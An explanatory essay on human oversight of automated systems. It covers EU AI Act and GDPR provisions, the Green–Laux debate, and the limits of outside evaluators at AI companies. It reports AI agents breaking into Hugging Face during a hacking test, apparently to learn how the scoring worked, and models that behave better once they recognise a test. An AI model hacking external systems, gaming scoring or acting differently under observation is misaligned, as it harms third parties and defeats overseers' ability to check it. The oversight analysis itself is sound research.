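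Information that arrives too late is of little use. Aghion and Tirole note that company directors and outside thesis examiners who wait for the final documents usually have to approve them. Too much work has a similar effect, because a boss with many decisions can study few of them. If the manager first hears of a release on the afternoon it is due, she will probably approve it. She would have more influence if she saw the list of planned tests before the engineer began.

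A late block is also more disruptive. Suppose withdrawing a release would do applicants 5 units of harm, and a fault would do them either 2 or 10. The manager should stop either fault before the release, but afterwards it makes sense to withdraw the software only for the larger one. Aghion and Tirole call an arrangement in which the boss can only step in afterwards "contingent delegation". It suits routine changes, which the engineer could release without asking, provided somebody would notice a serious fault soon enough to withdraw them.

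### Silence and reprisal

An office also has to decide whether an overseer's silence counts as approval. Under a 1938 American law, a company could start selling a new drug 60 days after applying unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the thalidomide application for the FDA, kept the drug off the market by repeatedly finding the evidence incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time. After thalidomide caused severe birth defects in other countries, Congress changed the law in 1962 to require the FDA's explicit approval. Kelsey was a physician and pharmacologist, and she needed more than 60 days. A non-expert who depends on other people for evidence is likely to need the extra time even more.

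At Johns Hopkins, a procedure continued unless the nurse spoke up. That was reasonable because she stood beside the doctor and could stop him at any moment. The manager doesn't watch the engineer work, so a change to who receives food aid should wait until she approves it. Small changes that staff can easily reverse, such as correcting the spelling on a form, could go ahead unless she objects, so that all work doesn't stop when she is on holiday.

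Her decision also depends on what happens to her afterwards. If her director blames her for every late release but nobody notices when she approves a bad one, she has a reason to approve too much. If she is blamed only for bad releases, she has a reason to block too much, and applicants wait longer for corrections. To reduce excessive approval, the office could put in writing that a block under the agreed criteria will not count against her and that only a named official outside the project can lift it. To reduce excessive blocking, it could record how long each block lasts and what the manager needs to see before she lifts it.

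### Blame without control

An overseer who lacks the means to use her power may still get the blame for a failure. Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone" in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the overseer takes the blame for a failure she had little control over, which protects the reputation of the technology and of the organisation behind it.

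One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel had gone out, which showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. Much of the blame fell on them, even though the panel was misleading.

The casework manager could be in a similar position if someone stole applicants' records after she signed off on a release. She may have confirmed only that the benefit amounts were correct, but the public would hear that she had approved the software. She would not be morally responsible for the theft on Sterz and colleagues' account, because she had no way of knowing about the risk. A nurse who watched a doctor skip a step and said nothing would be in a different position, because she knew the step was required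 and had the power to intervene.

### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act divides responsibility for human oversight between the companies that supply high-risk systems and the organisations that use them. Article 14(4), in the version published by the European Commission, concerns how suppliers must provide a system. As far as is "appropriate and proportionate", the people who oversee it must be able to do the following:

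- understand its relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for faults;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or override its output;
- interrupt it safely, for example with a stop button.

Article 26(2) requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support.

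As with the two-person check on biometric identification, neither provision explicitly requires overseers to understand how the system works inside. The competence that is "necessary" depends on which faults overseers are supposed to catch, and the provisions don't specify those faults. They also don't set a minimum share of faults that overseers must catch, although the studies of doctors and other professionals show that trained people often miss an AI's errors.

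The provisions cover some of what made the nurse's power effective, including training and the authority to intervene. They leave suppliers and users to decide when an overseer should block, how long she has to decide, and whether her silence counts as approval. "Necessary support" might include enough time and protection from reprisal, but the Act does not specify this.

Amendments to the Act have given organisations longer to prepare for its duties on high-risk systems. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the duties were postponed to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as assessing who qualifies for public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

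Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation generally gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, explains that if any human involvement is enough to take a decision outside this rule, an organisation can avoid it by having someone rubber-stamp the system's recommendations.

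To close the loophole, a group of European data-protection authorities issued guidelines in 2017 that require oversight to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture" and carried out by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score to decide whether to offer a contract.

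A European benefits office couldn't rely on a manager who approved whatever its AI recommended, and would have a harder time showing that she was meaningfully involved. Testing whether she catches planted errors would provide better evidence of meaningful involvement than the share of recommendations she overrules.

### Do oversight rules make flawed systems acceptable?

Ben Green thinks that rules of this kind can do more harm than good. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight expected of them. He argues that the policies also legitimise flawed systems, because an agency that could not defend an algorithm on its merits can still adopt it by promising that a person will have the final say. If the algorithm then causes harm, the agency and the vendor can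 blame that person.

Before a public agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to justify in writing why the algorithm is appropriate and to provide evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. If no such evidence existed, the agency would have to run experiments to produce it. The public could then review the plan before the agency went ahead.

Laux agrees that overseers are fallible and that rules should take this into account. He borrows from theories of democracy, according to which people can trust institutions partly because those institutions are designed on the assumption that officials may be incompetent or corrupt. Courts and regular elections are examples. He proposes six principles for doing the same with the people who oversee AI, mainly in public institutions. The benefits office might apply them like this:

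| Principle | In the benefits office |
|---|---|
| Justification | The office shows with test results that the manager can do her part |
| Periodical mandates | Outside auditors serve for a fixed term |
| Collective decisions | Several people decide disputed cases |
| Limited powers | A second body can challenge the auditors' findings |
| Accountability | Applicants can appeal, and courts can review decisions |
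| Transparency | The office publishes how its oversight works and how well it performs |

Laux expects these principles to improve overseers' incentives, but some of them could make overseers less competent. Rotating auditors are harder for a vendor to influence, but they may have to leave just as they begin to understand the system. A group can correct its members' mistakes or amplify them. An appeals process might alert the casework manager to wrong benefit amounts after the fact, but it would not help her recognise an open database before the release.

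Green and Laux both want evidence that oversight works. Laux supports much of Green's plan for written justifications but is more cautious about what they can prove. An office can test whether oversight prevents injuries, but where people disagree about what is fair, Laux warns that a written justification could make a contested answer look certain and hide the disagreement. He also wants to keep human control over technology, and presents his principles as a way to prevent the worst outcomes and improve overseers' performance.

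Green's objection is most convincing when an organisation relies on an overseer to catch faults she can't recognise. If the benefits office answers every question about data security by pointing to the manager's approval, it would be better off without that approval, because it would then have to find someone who can test it. The objection is weaker for benefit amounts, where the manager has a clear criterion and the office can measure how well she applies it. The office could list the faults that her block is supposed to prevent, and postpone the launch until someone else is responsible for the others.

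## What can outside overseers see and stop inside AI companies?

At the companies that build the most advanced AI systems, the power to stop work and the knowledge needed to use that power mostly belong to different organisations. Directors can overrule executives, legislators can pass laws and officials can enforce them, but few of these people could tell whether a new model's training was going wrong. Outside evaluators are more likely to notice, but they usually can't stop it.

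Several of the best-known evaluators are small nonprofits. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) studies the risk of people losing control of AI, Apollo Research looks for models that secretly work against their developers, and Transluce builds tools for examining how models behave. CNBC (2026) reports that METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, while the leading AI companies employ thousands. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR describes its early work on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude as informal pilots under confidentiality agreements and says nobody should regard them as audits or meaningful oversight.

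Suppose a company's monitoring software misses some of its agents' misbehaviour. To get a training run stopped for that reason, an evaluator needs access to the monitoring records and enough time to notice the problem. The company has to let the evaluator report it in useful detail, the report has to reach someone who can block the run, and that person has to act on it. If each of these five steps succeeds 80% of the time, only about a third of such problems lead to a block.

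### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. OpenAI let researchers from two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, examine its internal records of the incident, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). METR took no payment. The three-person team initially had two days at OpenAI's offices but ended up with six, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

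METR's report of 26 August made two findings that nobody could have established from outside the company. It found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, and it concluded that the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to learn how the test's scoring worked, not to steal the answers.

The agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. If all three investigators had read for ten hours a day for all six days, they would have had about nine seconds for each item. They therefore left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they acknowledged in their report have much worse judgement than human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that these agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. This unreliability matters more for the conclusion about motive than for the number of agents involved, because inferring motive requires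 interpreting the messages.

The investigation shows that outsiders can learn a lot quickly if a company opens its records. But OpenAI decided whether to invite them and how long they could stay, and the attack was over before it invited them.

### Why evaluators want to be inside

Evaluators used to do most of their testing on finished models, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A company may use a model internally for months before releasing it, and many risks depend on the company's own procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo, said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that public release is no longer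 the important barrier to harm.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress and pledged to embed independent evaluators in his company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same, with "employee-like access".

Anthropic's first embedded evaluators come from Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. They test safeguards and assess whether models behave in line with human values. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that they will have employee-like access, and that Accenture has a separate deal to promote Anthropic's products to businesses. Anthropic pays for the evaluation directly, but has said that funding should eventually come from governments or a common pool. It has also said that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should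 see or how they should report.

### What OpenAI's evaluators may see

On 16 November, OpenAI announced pilots with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. The terms differ by evaluator, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its own in unusual detail. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff may examine a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They may read the models' raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers), selected internal tests, and many records of earlier tests. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether they get it, and Transluce says this is not employee-like access. Transluce accepts no fee, but OpenAI pays for the computing and must approve each member of the team.

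Apollo is sending six people to OpenAI for four months. They will assess whether training rewarded models for undermining their developers' controls, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it has happened in internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the team can speak freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they have to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. None of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

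METR's first assessment covers OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. METR can set its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledged that the work would be narrower than METR had proposed in October. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) likens this arrangement to contract work.

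OpenAI told its critics that there are no settled standards for embedded evaluation, that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators, and that evaluators can ask to meet other employees. But the complaints continued in early December, when EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) quoted Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, as saying that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training".

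Narrow access can still produce useful evidence about the part an evaluator sees. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI picked credible partners for valuable investigations but fell short of Altman's promise. A director or official could misread "Apollo found no problem" as a finding about the company, when it concerns a single stage of training.

### What they may publish

Transluce controls what its report says, but OpenAI can ask it to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can't publish any results about internal-only models, although these may be the ones the public knows least about. Under a further restriction, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how this limits the conclusions.

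Each company in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) received a private report, and METR could disclose only the non-public details that the company approved.

A later METR report on Anthropic shows how much readers may lose when a report is redacted. Anthropic gave METR internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, and let it interview researchers. METR concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. But Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic had METR remove the analysis of what might slow this improvement. METR noted that the redactions included some of the findings that most influenced its conclusions about risk.

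Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the decision in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the missing details were commercially sensitive and would help others speed up too. That is a serious reason to withhold them from competitors, but not from a board or a regulator bound to secrecy. In the Transluce pilot, for example, the full report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can take disputes over access and redactions directly to the committee.

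### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators depend on employees to tell them where to look. In October 2026, a dispute became public over OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been METR's main technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026) quotes a post in which he wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. He wrote that OpenAI gave no details. Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied.

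OpenAI says an investigation found that the three researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. According to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), it denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns but gave no more specific reasons. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that OpenAI also indicated the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation.

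The public evidence doesn't show whether OpenAI or the researchers are right. They may be describing some of the same conversations, which OpenAI considers a breach of policy and the researchers consider their work. Either way, an employee who can't tell which conversations are allowed has a reason to avoid evaluators. The three researchers wrote to the Safety and Security Committee that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak.

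OpenAI said it agreed with the letter's recommendations and remained committed to outside evaluators. It could reduce the uncertainty by publishing a list of what employees may tell an embedded evaluator without asking first. The requirement to involve OpenAI when an unapproved employee approaches Apollo discourages employees from coming forward, because those with the most to report may not want their managers to know.

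### What evaluators' tests cannot show

Even with full access, evaluators can't establish that a model is safe. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to know whether results apply much beyond the specific settings of a test. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford University, added that testing is less accurate for groups of agents than for single models, because more things can vary.

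Models may also recognise a test and behave better than usual. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of ordinary situations. If it behaves the same way in tests, 100 test scenarios have an 87% chance of revealing the problem. If it recognises 90% of the tests and behaves perfectly in those, the chance falls to 18%. A clean result would then be weak evidence of safety, even if the evaluators had worked carefully.

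Lack of time further limits what outside evaluators can check. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' abilities in biology, disclosed that OpenAI had agreed to give it five business days with the Astra model before release. SecureBio received four and reduced the scope of its work. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, states that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

The tests can still support limited conclusions. Mallen thinks there is fairly strong evidence that when current models cheat on a task, they aren't pursuing a long-term goal beyond it. A narrow claim like this, given with the reasons for it, is more useful to a lay overseer than a general assurance that a model passed.

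### Who can stop a training run?

For now, companies mostly decide what outside overseers can see and stop. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next advanced model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's security and alignment. No evaluator ordered the delay. Evaluators can't decide when a company has crossed one of its own safety thresholds, either. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read the report on Anthropic as evidence that the company had already passed the point its safety policy calls "dramatic acceleration", but Anthropic is responsible for applying that policy.

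OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has more formal authority than any evaluator. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that the committee could halt a model's release. The committee's chair at that time, Zico Kolter, was a professor of machine learning, so it included at least one expert. But the committee relies on the company and its evaluators for information about what happens in training.

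The voluntary White House accord of September 2026 gave outsiders no new power to block what AI companies do. Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI signed the one-page document and pledged to monitor their systems' capabilities and to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. The Associated Press reports in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the accord also covers internal controls and a board committee. CNBC found it was still unclear who would fund the evaluators, what they would see and who they would report to.

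| | Anthropic and Faculty | OpenAI and Transluce | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the evaluator | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves individual staff | Each company |
| Who pays | Anthropic | Transluce takes no fee; OpenAI covers computing | Not settled |
| What the evaluator sees | Employee-like access | Selected models, tests and records | Not settled |
| What the evaluator may publish | No agreed standard | Findings on released models, after redactions | Not settled |
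| Who can stop a run or release | Anthropic | OpenAI, including its board committee for releases | Each company |

California has started to regulate who may act as an evaluator. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom signed one bill that sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, which check AI companies' safety, and another that creates a state registry of AI auditors. The FRONTIER Act, proposed in Congress, also provides for such organisations. Andrew Freedman, whose nonprofit Fathom helped draft the act, argues that without government oversight, evaluators who rely on AI companies for revenue would have an incentive to approve whatever they see. A licence helps a lay director check an evaluator's standing, but it doesn't by itself give the evaluator access or a veto.

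*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that companies pay perhaps 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund, which would choose and pay the evaluators. It cites Arthur Andersen, the auditor that overlooked fraud at Enron while earning millions from the company in consulting fees. The fund would prevent companies from using fees to pressure evaluators, but companies would still control evaluators' access. METR takes no payment from AI companies, yet it has disclosed that its need for unreleased models and free computing gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them.

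In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei proposes mandatory tests by government agencies or licensed outside organisations, covering training and internal use as well as release. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that under the proposal the government could block models it judged unsafe. Companies might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successors. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait voluntarily. Critics quoted by Common Dreams think the proposal is too weak, and Representative Greg Casar wants to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control.

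Without legal powers of this kind, evaluation may do little good or even some harm. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* argues that evaluations make sense only if regulations require action on worrying results, and that they draw effort away from passing such regulations. The first claim seems too strong, since METR's findings on Hugging Face and on the speed of Anthropic's progress gave legislators and the public information they would otherwise have lacked. But a company can still ignore an alarming report.

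### How a lay director could check a report

A director who can't judge an evaluator's technical work can still find out how much the evaluator was able to do. She can ask which version of the model the evaluator tested, how much time it had, what access it requested and what the company refused. Transluce has promised to publish its requests and the company's answers. AEF-1 includes questions about working conditions and conflicts of interest, and the answers would let her compare evaluators' positions.

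She should also ask which conclusions rest on records the evaluators saw themselves and which rest on the company's statements. For example, if Apollo reports no sign of sabotage in internal use, she can ask what share of that use the monitoring records cover. If they cover 60%, the report gives her little reason for confidence about the other 40%.

The director can also ask how likely the evaluators were to find a problem if there was one. As with the planted errors in the benefits office, the company could hide known examples of misbehaviour among the records, and the director would only have to count how many the evaluators found. She should have someone outside the project choose the examples, because the company could pick easy ones.

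When AI agents did much of the reading, an overseer can ask how many of their conclusions a person checked against the original records. If people checked 200 at random and found no errors, the error rate is probably below 1.5%. If nobody checked any, she should treat the conclusions as leads to investigate.

Directors can also meet evaluators without the company's executives present. New York Stock Exchange rules already require audit committees to meet financial auditors separately from management. A board could use such a meeting to read the unredacted report and ask what the evaluators would have investigated with more time or access.

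Like the benefits office, the board should decide in advance which results would stop a run, such as monitoring that misses more than a set share of planted cases. It could also count it as a failed check if the company refuses essential access.
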